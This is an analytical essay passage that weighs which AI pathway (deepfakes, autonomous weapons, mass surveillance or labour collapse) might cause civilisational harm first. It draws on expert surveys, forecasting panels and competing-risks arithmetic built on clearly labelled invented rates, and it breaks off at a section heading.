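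The letter on autonomous weapons, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, was more accurate. Judging by the Kargu, it was about right on when such weapons would become feasible. The signatories also warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army and available on the black market. So far, drones with human pilots have taken that role, but the letter gave no date for this prediction, so it may still come true. The Russian ambassador's reassurance that such weapons were decades away was less accurate, since it came in the year the Kargu appeared.

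Ovadya, who had warned about online misinformation before the 2016 American election, predicted "reality apathy" in a 2018 interview with BuzzFeed News, meaning that people faced with endless fakes would stop trying to find out what is true. Ovadya also expected software to write convincing messages in the name of a victim's friends, and criminals now do much the same with cloned voices. The tools now exist, but apathy has not spread on the scale Ovadya feared. Because the prediction had no deadline, it could be either late or mistaken. The narrower prediction that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections has fared worse, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists it among the risks that had "not materialized".

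For the UCL exercise, 31 people from universities, government and business judged each crime by its harm, its profit, how easily criminals could carry it out and how hard it would be to stop. They were right to worry about impersonation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. But the participants also put driverless vehicles used as weapons in the top group, and no wave of such attacks has followed. The list had no separate entry for sexual deepfakes of ordinary people, the form of deepfake abuse that now has the most victims.

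Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar mistake in a 2021 essay. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his predictions about the technology up to 2026 were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he has conceded. People seem to be better at predicting AI's capabilities than how others will use them.

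An early warning gives societies longer to prepare for a danger that is still coming, but a warning about the wrong danger may lead them to prepare for the wrong thing. That is a good reason to prefer general defences to plans built around one forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The risk of misdirected preparation still isn't reassuring, because sexual deepfakes spread while most public concern was about deepfakes in politics.

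The record also gives little support to the third premise. No treaty stopped autonomous weapons, and no large programme rescued the 47 per cent. When the worst didn't happen, it was mostly because the technology was adopted slowly or the prediction was wrong, not because people had built defences. The record covers only four famous warnings, none of them about mass surveillance.

### Faster than electricity

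The most obvious reply is that AI won't take 40 years. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* presents electricity as the model for making a technology safe in layers, but says AI is moving at "an unprecedented speed". Factory owners had to rebuild their factories for electricity, whereas people can use AI on computers they already own. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's old records.

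In *What is the Goal of AI-Fueled Productivity?*, Gyude Moore, a former Liberian minister, worries that each wave of automation may arrive before workers have recovered from the last, which would make adjustment "cumulative rather than transitional". Suppose each wave displaces 5 per cent of workers, and each of them needs four years to settle into new work. If a wave comes every ten years, at most 5 per cent of workers are displaced at any time, but if one comes every year, the share rises to about 20 per cent and stays there.

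Slow change could still end badly. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that people turned to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they will turn to when machines take over mental work too. If AI eventually replaces people in most of what they do, "normal" seems the wrong word even if the change takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what AI should do and supervise it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense.

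Factories show the limits of that answer. Much factory work already consists of supervising machines, and American factories produce far more than in 1979 with about a third fewer workers. The others found jobs elsewhere because other industries still needed workers. As AI makes fewer mistakes, companies will have less reason to pay supervisors. Regulation could require companies to keep people in control, as Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest, but the jobs would then depend on politics rather than on the market.

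### Adaptation can do harm

Even successful adaptation can come too late for the people who need it. In the Industrial Revolution, many British workers died before their pay caught up with output. Pay lagged for decades and caught up only with the help of labour laws, schooling and social insurance, according to Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent.

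A defence against one danger can help create another. Dynamite gave small groups a cheap way to kill, and the bombings that followed helped expand FBI surveillance, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes. After anarchists bombed several American cities in 1919, J. Edgar Hoover built a card index of suspected radicals, and officials arrested thousands of people, many without warrants. A government frightened by AI-assisted terrorism could respond in the same way with far better tools. Similarly, people can protect themselves from deepfakes by trusting no recordings, but this makes it easier for liars to dismiss real ones as fake.

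### What survival proves

Most societies have survived every new technology so far, but that record doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a disaster has the same chance every year, 11 years without one since the 2015 letter rule out only annual chances above about 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and even those 81 years rule out only annual chances above about 3.6 per cent. At 3.6 per cent a year, a nuclear war would have even odds of happening within 19 years. Years when AI was weak are also a poor guide to the risks once it is strong.

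Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the economic effects should be slow, rather than relying only on a record of survival. They also reject numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, partly because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. That objection is fair, but it also makes the history of electricity a doubtful guide to catastrophe. That history supports a prediction about how fast companies will change much better than a prediction that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime.

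### Where the delay helps

The argument works best for labour collapse. Employers have to reorganise before they can replace most of their staff, the damage appears in figures that governments already collect, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. The argument would fail if AI learned to do nearly everything before governments found another way to support people.

The argument that slow adoption gives societies time to adapt applies only partly to deepfakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so the delay gives little protection. Societies can adapt to fraud because victims can see what went wrong and banks can change their checks. A gradual loss of trust is harder to correct because, as with the harm from social media, people may still be arguing about the cause after the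 damage is done.

Mass surveillance is harder to correct, mainly because adaptation depends on journalists, courts and opposition parties that can expose mistakes and force changes. A government that uses surveillance to silence them removes society's means of adapting. Government agencies can be slow to adopt new technology, but the delay helps only if people use it to respond. It can also be short, as when Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology within a quarter of local unrest.

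Autonomous weapons fit this argument worst, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from it. Their reasoning suggests why. They observe that if a person must approve every decision a machine makes, either the person tends to approve without checking or a less careful competitor wins. Critics of military AI fear the same outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. An army that adopts an unreliable weapon expects the enemy to suffer most of the harm, and in a war it can't wait decades to find out whether that is true.

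## What expert rankings and forecasts say, and why they disagree

Several groups have collected numerical estimates of AI catastrophe, although Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates. Hardly any of the experts ranked the four pathways directly, though their answers appear to put weapons well ahead of deepfakes and job loss. The surveys also used such different thresholds for harm that one person could consistently answer 21 per cent in one and less than 1 per cent in another.

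### 272 experts and 24 risks

The most detailed ranking comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The team asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. On the study's scale, harm is catastrophic if it reaches about 1 million deaths or $100 billion.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

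| Category | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to deceive, persuade, hack or design weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Autonomous weapons, malware, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Wealth and control passing to the owners of AI | 18.0% | 11% |
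| False information | Errors that AI systems spread by accident | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Lost jobs, worse jobs, dependence on employers | Over 11% | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Propaganda, censorship and malicious surveillance | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts | At least 5% | 5–10% |
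| Fraud and scams | Impersonation, blackmail and sexual images | At least 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges in the last three rows follow from two of the study's results. Even with mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10 per cent. One of those five, environmental harm, is not in the table. The 7 per cent for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

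The average estimate for weapons is 8.2 percentage points higher than for false information. The 95 per cent interval runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information. If the two groups of experts were independent, the gap would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so it is probably not due to chance, though it barely exceeds that margin. The 3-point gap between weapons and power centralisation could easily be due to chance. These margins measure only how much the average would change with a different sample of similar experts, and don't account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

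The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which weakens the comparison further. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 71 in false information and 66 in inequality and unemployment. Ratings for two risks may therefore differ partly because different experts rated them.

Another question avoids this problem by letting every expert choose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first again, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose them. Power centralisation followed at 23.5 per cent, then disinformation, surveillance and influence at 22.1 per cent, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities at 21.6 per cent each.

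With mitigations, the lead of weapons over job loss shrinks to one point. The experts apparently thought cheap measures would reduce the risk from weapons a lot but do little about inequality, which one of them called "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks with the highest starting figures also had the most room to fall. They described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined measures as different as a national retraining programme and a voluntary code of conduct.

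The experts in the study also thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They considered the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### Where the four pathways went

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses 24 categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks, which were not designed to compare these four pathways. Only labour collapse has something close to its own category. The category definitions explain much of the ranking.

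Readers can infer very little about deepfakes from the 12.8 per cent for false information. The category covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", such as a chatbot that invents a medical dose. A deepfake made to swing an election belongs under disinformation, and one made to rob or humiliate somebody belongs under fraud. If deepfakes lead people to stop agreeing on facts, that harm belongs under loss of consensus reality. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, also mentioned deepfakes and surveillance when explaining dangerous capabilities to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. An expert worried about deepfakes could reasonably have chosen any of these four other categories.

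Listing disinformation and loss of consensus reality as separate options probably split the vote for deepfakes in the question about top concerns. If nobody chose both, 43.7 per cent of the experts chose one of them, which would put a merged category far ahead of weapons. If everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, the merged category would get 22.1 per cent and stay behind weapons. The true figure is somewhere in between, and much of it would reflect concern about written propaganda and surveillance rather than deepfakes.

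Autonomous weapons have the opposite problem, since they share a category with much else that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an expert gave autonomous weapons a 3 per cent chance of causing one by 2030, nuclear weapons 2 per cent, biological weapons 8 per cent and cyberattacks 10 per cent. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.90) = 21.3 per cent

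That is almost exactly the study's figure, although autonomous weapons contribute very little to it. The individual numbers are invented, and nobody knows how the experts divided the total. But Slattery explained the high ranking in terms of hacking, since AI is good at writing code and most infrastructure depends on software.

The instructions add to this problem because experts had to use the most severe level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks", just as a war with a million dead would.

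The same rule makes it easy for job loss to reach the top level. If 400,000 people earning $50,000 a year were out of work for five years, they would lose $100 billion in total. Those people would make up about a quarter of 1 per cent of the American workforce, which is far short of labour collapse. One expert quoted by PPC Land complained that 200 graphic designers losing a year's pay would already count as substantial harm, even if everyone else was better off.

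Mass surveillance is the hardest pathway to find in the results, and no figure in the study measures the chance of a surveillance state. The study groups surveillance with propaganda and has a separate category for loss of privacy, which mostly covers leaked or inferred personal data. The lock-in that makes surveillance dangerous arguably belongs under a third category, power centralisation, whose definition mentions control of AI and unequal benefits but not cameras or police.

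Two other high-ranking categories are conditions that make the other risks worse. Slattery called competition between AI developers "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between two countries leads one of them to field unreliable weapons, the resulting disaster could be counted under competitive dynamics, weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against adding up the percentages. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which the experts did not claim.

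Splitting a danger into parts can make people think it more likely. In the 1990s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent. A survey with one entry for "AI" might therefore get quite a different total from a survey that splits AI into 24 entries, even if respondents hold the same beliefs.

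### The forecasting panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely an AI-driven event of any kind was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among AI experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 35 per cent among members of the public.

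If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035 for the experts. (Medians don't strictly multiply like this, but the result should be about right.)

These forecasters most often named infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most were not thinking of deepfakes, surveillance or job loss. The first AI disaster to make headlines may therefore be unrelated to the four pathways. For example, a power grid fault could kill 50 people one winter without bringing any society near collapse.

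People could also dispute whether such an event has already happened. The strike on the school at Minab, three months before the survey, killed far more than 50 people, so it would count if AI had clearly caused it. Forecasts of "AI-driven" harm depend on settling such arguments about blame, which could get harder as AI becomes part of more systems.

The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert's forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

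| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died. The debate over whether AI is a normal technology involves much the same disagreement.

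Both questions count only deaths or financial damage, so neither could produce a high figure for surveillance or labour collapse on its own.

### Leaders, AI researchers and the public

Each year the World Economic Forum asks leaders and specialists from business, government and universities to estimate the severity of more than 30 global risks. In its 2026 ranking for the next ten years, extreme weather and two other environmental risks took the top three places. Misinformation and disinformation came fourth, adverse outcomes of AI technologies fifth and inequality seventh. In the ranking for the next two years, misinformation and disinformation came second, behind economic confrontation between countries, while inequality was again seventh and adverse outcomes of AI came 30th.

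AI ranks 25 places higher over ten years than over two, which suggests that the respondents see it as a danger that has yet to build up. They could count a deepfake either as misinformation, which they ranked as an urgent risk, or as AI, which they did not. Their short-term top ten also included armed conflict between states, but did not specify the weapons. The ranking mainly supports the view that false information is an immediate problem, which is a much weaker claim than that deepfakes will be the first to cause civilisational harm.

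AI researchers gave a similar answer in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about the next 30 years, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73 per cent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71 per cent for worsening economic inequality. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The respondents had known ChatGPT for less than a year, and deepfakes were the most visible AI danger at the time.

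The public worries more about job losses than experts do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that somebody could use it to stir up political chaos. Nearly half said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts the same questions. Similar shares were highly concerned about inaccurate information, at 66 per cent of the public and 70 per cent of the experts, but 56 per cent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25 per cent of the experts.

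The experts may be less worried than the public because they know more about what AI can't do or because their own jobs are safer, but nobody can tell which from a poll. Being more worried also doesn't necessarily mean thinking a disaster is more likely. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a major AI disaster was much less likely than the experts did.

| Survey | What people judged | Horizon | Threshold | Result |
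|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophe from each AI risk | 5 years | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable harm to rights, truth or democracy | Weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%; false information 12.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Chance of a major AI-driven event | To 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |
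| Same panel | Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI | To 2030 | A tenth of humanity dead within five years | Experts 0.08% to 1% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Severity of global risks | 2 and 10 years | None | Misinformation 2nd, then 4th; AI 30th, then 5th |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Concern that AI scenarios deserve | 30 years | None | False information 86%; authoritarian control 73%; inequality 71% |
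| Pew, 2024 | Own concern about job losses | None | None | Public 56%; AI experts 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Own concern about AI | None | None | Political chaos 77%; permanent job loss 71% |

People who estimated the probability of a defined disaster ranked weapons or infrastructure first. Those who rated how severe or worrying a danger was, with no threshold, tended to rank false information first. These answers are compatible because a danger can be widespread and still be unlikely to kill a million people.

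### Why the probabilities don't match

The difference between two expert groups' probability estimates is harder to explain. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The forecasting panel's experts gave a roughly 16 per cent chance that, by 2031, AI of any kind would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. An event that kills a million people can't be more likely than one that kills at least 50, so either the groups really disagree or they were counting different things.

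The panel and the Delphi experts were probably counting different things, at least in part. The panel's question was about a single event, whereas the Delphi experts could add up five years of harm. If AI helped criminals steal $20 billion a year, the total would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The Delphi study also counted damage that has no death toll or price, such as a total surveillance state. Both differences would raise the Delphi figures.

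The Delphi study and the panel may give such different probabilities mostly because they define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths, while the panel's is a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, found that the chance of a war passing a given number of battle deaths is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, the panel's threshold would be about 28 times less likely to be crossed, and the Delphi study's 21 per cent would become about 0.75 per cent, which is within the panel's range of 0.08 to 1 per cent. This assumes that AI catastrophes resemble wars, which they might not.

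Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus once gave a 75 per cent chance of a yes to the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which required only 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a hundredth of the panel's financial threshold. Only 135 people had taken part, and the figure is old, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

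It is also unclear how much of the harm would have happened without AI. A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the researchers' online forum post announcing the Delphi study, asked whether AI had raised these risks or was only associated with them all because people now use it for practically everything. Criminals, for example, stole money online before they had chatbots. One of the study's experts was similarly unsure whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm AI added.

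The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast catastrophes from every cause as well as from AI, which partly shows how much AI adds to the total risk. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. But the risk attributed to AI may not all be additional. If an automated clash at sea led to nuclear war, the forecasters might count it as an AI catastrophe, although the arsenals existed long before and a human error could also have set them off.

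Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Hadshar describes a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say this pattern is one reason their own figures may be too high, particularly since people who worry about AI are more likely to join a study of its risks.

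However, superforecasters in the 2026 survey thought an event with 50 deaths more likely than the experts did, so they are not simply more optimistic. They seem to expect frequent trouble that societies usually contain. That fits their training in looking at how often similar things have happened, which works well for accidents but poorly for a disaster with no precedent.

### Probability times severity

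Many risk managers rank dangers by multiplying probability by severity. The Delphi team did something close to this. It numbered the levels of harm from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic and averaged them according to the experts' probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example, which is risk A in the table below. Its expected severity is

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

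Risk B is an invented rival that is more often harmless and more often catastrophic.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 | About 250,000 |
| Risk B | 45% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 2.30 | About 750,000 |

A is worse by expected severity, but B is three times as bad by the measure in the last column, which assumes 10 deaths for substantial harm, 10,000 for severe harm and 5 million for catastrophic harm, all within the study's definitions. The order reverses because severity is scored from 1 to 5, so going from severe to catastrophic adds one point, the same as going from negligible to minor, even though it may mean millions more deaths.

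Something similar seems to have happened in the study. PPC Land reports that, under business as usual, environmental harm had a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe and false information had a 12.8 per cent chance. Yet false information is among the five risks with the highest expected severity, at 3.44, and environmental harm is not. Weapons and cyberattacks score 3.49, only 0.05 points more than false information, so expected severity obscures most of the difference in their chances of catastrophe.

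The pathway with the greatest expected harm may not be the one most likely to cause civilisational harm first. Suppose that, within ten years, one pathway has a 20 per cent chance of killing 1.5 million people and another has a 2 per cent chance of killing 100 million. Expected deaths are 300,000 for the first and 2 million for the second, so a government should probably spend more on preventing the second. But the first is ten times as likely to kill at least a million people. Much of the disagreement between people who fear deepfakes and people who fear weapons may come from confusing how much harm to expect with which harm is likely to come first.

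Organisations often simplify further by using a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers into boxes such as "high likelihood, low severity". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

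A two-by-two risk matrix can lead people to deal with a smaller risk before a larger one. Suppose a probability above 50 per cent counts as likely and damage above 50 out of 100 counts as severe. A hazard that is high on only one measure is rated "medium", and one that is low on both is rated "low". A 65 per cent chance of 10 points of damage is then medium, with expected damage of 6.5 points, while a 45 per cent chance of 30 points is low, with expected damage of 13.5 points.

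Cox found that risk matrices perform worst, sometimes worse than random choice, when the more likely hazards are less severe. The four pathways seem to fit this pattern. Deepfake fraud happens every day and has not caused any society to collapse, while a war between automated forces is unlikely in any given year but could kill millions. A matrix is still a convenient way to start a discussion, and the Delphi team avoided the worst faults of matrices by asking for a full set of probabilities. But the team's chart plots expected severity against the chance of substantial or worse harm. Expected severity already includes that chance, so a risk that is likely to do moderate damage scores high on both axes.

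### Does worry about one risk crowd out others?

Some critics of AI companies argue that people can't worry about everything at once, and that talk of human extinction draws attention away from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Their argument draws on the psychological idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one danger leaves less for the rest. If worry is limited in this way, rankings of the dangers matter more.

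In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described its immediate harms or promoted its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

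In three large experiments, people who read about existential danger became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as misinformation and job loss. In every group, immediate harms concerned people more than existential ones did. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts. But the experiments compared existential risks with immediate ones, so they don't establish whether fear of autonomous weapons would reduce concern about surveillance.

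Public worry may also be the wrong thing to measure, because people can worry about many dangers at once, while legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Most American states now have laws on political deepfakes, while the federal bill on agencies' purchases of personal data never passed the Senate. Concern about deepfakes may not have crowded out the data bill, though. Deepfake laws cost little and have few opponents, whereas police and intelligence agencies want to keep buying data, so the bill might well have failed anyway.

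## How to calculate which comes first

Separate forecasts for each pathway don't show which will come first, because a pathway can be almost certain to cross its threshold one day and still come second. Medical statisticians have a standard method for such problems, called competing risks analysis. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that rules out the one under study. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. The method also works for events that people survive, such as a diagnosis, if the question is which happens first. It therefore applies to the four pathways, since several could eventually cross their thresholds but only one can be first.

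### Rates and shares

The calculation needs a hazard rate for each pathway, the chance per year that it crosses its threshold, given that none has done so yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains how to turn such a rate into a probability. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of the event within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. This is slightly below 12 per cent because the later months matter only if the event hasn't already happened. The paper is about humans losing control of AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any danger.

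Let hᵢ(t) be the rate of pathway *i* at time *t*, and h(t) the rates of all the pathways added together. The chance that none has crossed by time *t* is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is h added up from now until *t*

The chance that pathway *i* is first, and crosses by time *T*, is

Pᵢ(T) = ∫₀ᵀ hᵢ(t) × S(t) dt

The integral adds up the chance that *i* comes first over every possible time t. For *i* to come first at t, nothing can have crossed earlier, which has probability S(t), and *i* must then cross, which it does at rate hᵢ(t).

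If the rates never change, the formula becomes

Pᵢ(T) = (hᵢ ÷ h) × (1 − e^(−hT))

The second bracket is the chance that at least one pathway has crossed by time *T*. It approaches 1 as *T* grows, so a pathway's eventual chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the yearly rate is 1 per cent for deepfakes, 2 per cent for autonomous weapons, 1.5 per cent for mass surveillance and 0.5 per cent for labour collapse. Suppose also that after five years AI becomes able to do most paid work, and the rate for labour collapse jumps to 8 per cent while the others stay the same.

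| Pathway | Rate, first 5 years | Rate afterwards | First, within 5 years | First, within 10 years | First, in all futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 1% | 1% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Autonomous weapons | 2% | 2% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 21% |
| Mass surveillance | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 11.0% | 16% |
| Labour collapse | 0.5% | 8% | 2.2% | 25.4% | 52% |
| Any of the four | 5% | 12.5% | 22.1% | 58.3% | 100% |

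Over five years, autonomous weapons are the most likely to cause civilisational harm first, and labour collapse is the least likely. Over ten years, labour collapse is clearly the most likely, having overtaken weapons about a year and a half after its rate jumped. Two people who agree on every rate could therefore still give different answers if one is thinking about the next five years and the other about the whole future.

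Calculating each pathway's chance as if it were the only danger is a common mistake. Over five years, this gives 4.9, 9.5, 7.2 and 2.5 per cent, which add up to 24.1 per cent instead of 22.1 because futures in which two pathways cause civilisational harm are counted twice. The error grows with the risks. Among Canadian patients with heart failure, Austin and colleagues found that the usual single-risk method put the five-year chance of dying of cardiovascular disease at 43.0 per cent. Accounting for patients who died of something else first lowered it to 36.8 per cent.

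Uncertainty about a pathway's rate also affects its chance of coming first. Suppose all the rates stay constant over time, but the rate for weapons is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that weapons come first falls from 40 to 34 per cent. The high rate raises that chance by less than the low rate reduces it, because each further increase in a pathway's rate adds less to its chance of coming first.

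A pathway can also become more likely to come first without becoming more dangerous. If the rates stayed constant over time and a treaty halved the rate for weapons, surveillance would become the most likely to come first, at 37.5 per cent, even though its own rate had not changed. Austin and colleagues found the same effect in reverse. Heart patients who also had cancer were less likely to die of heart disease because cancer killed many of them first. Among patients still alive, those with cancer died of heart disease at almost the same rate as those without it.

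### Further progress or wider use

The example assumes that labour's rate will jump. If it never does, weapons come first in 40 per cent of futures and labour in 10 per cent. Someone unsure whether the rate will jump can average the two sets of results, weighting each by its probability. Labour then leads only if the chance of a jump is about 50 per cent or higher.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance. If that were the chance of the jump, weapons would come first in 37 per cent of futures and labour in 16 per cent. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so they hadn't seen most of 2026's advances. But even if they had expected rapid progress, few would have accepted a rate as high as 8 per cent. At the pessimistic end of their range for rapid progress,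 45.5 per cent of American adults would still be in the workforce in 2050, according to HCAMag, a human resources news site. Someone who thinks Korinek and Suh's faster simulations are realistic would find 8 per cent too low.

Gan borrows a distinction from Nick Bostrom that helps explain why progress affects the pathways so differently. State hazard, the danger of having a technology in use, builds up with time. Step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable version, builds up with progress, however long that takes. A pause in AI development stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building up.

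Deepfakes are mostly a state hazard, since the tools already exist and the remaining steps depend on how people use and react to them. Saeri and colleagues quote an expert in the Delphi study who was worried about voice-cloning scams and political misinformation, and who wrote that such risks "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Surveillance is only partly a state hazard, because reading everyone's messages is already affordable but replacing police and soldiers would take much better machines. An accidental clash between automated warships requires only that navies deploy more of what they have, while a swarm able to kill a million people depends at least as much on factories as on better AI. Labour collapse depends most on further AI progress, because today's AI still leaves too much work for people, however widely employers use it.

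People's general view of AI therefore affects which pathway they put first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* contrasts two such views. People who hold the first think the danger comes from AI spreading unevenly, being used unreliably and becoming available to more people. Those who hold the second expect increasingly autonomous systems and worry about concentrated power and loss of control. The first view gives little reason to expect the rate for labour collapse to jump, so it favours the pathways that need only wider use of AI.

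A pause would also change the order. If AI stopped improving for ten years and labour's rate stayed at 0.5 per cent, the chance of any crossing in that time would fall from 58.3 to 39.3 per cent. Weapons would be the most likely to cross first, at 15.7 per cent, against 3.9 per cent for labour. This assumes the other three rates don't depend on AI progress, which is too simple, at least for surveillance.

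The best available forecasts suggest that faster AI progress also raises the overall danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and about 0.05 per cent if it is slow. In both cases the rate roughly halves after 2050. These figures are approximate because medians don't convert exactly to hazard rates. The experts apparently don't expect the rates to stay constant, so the simple formula that assumes they do is suitable only for short periods.

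### Linked pathways

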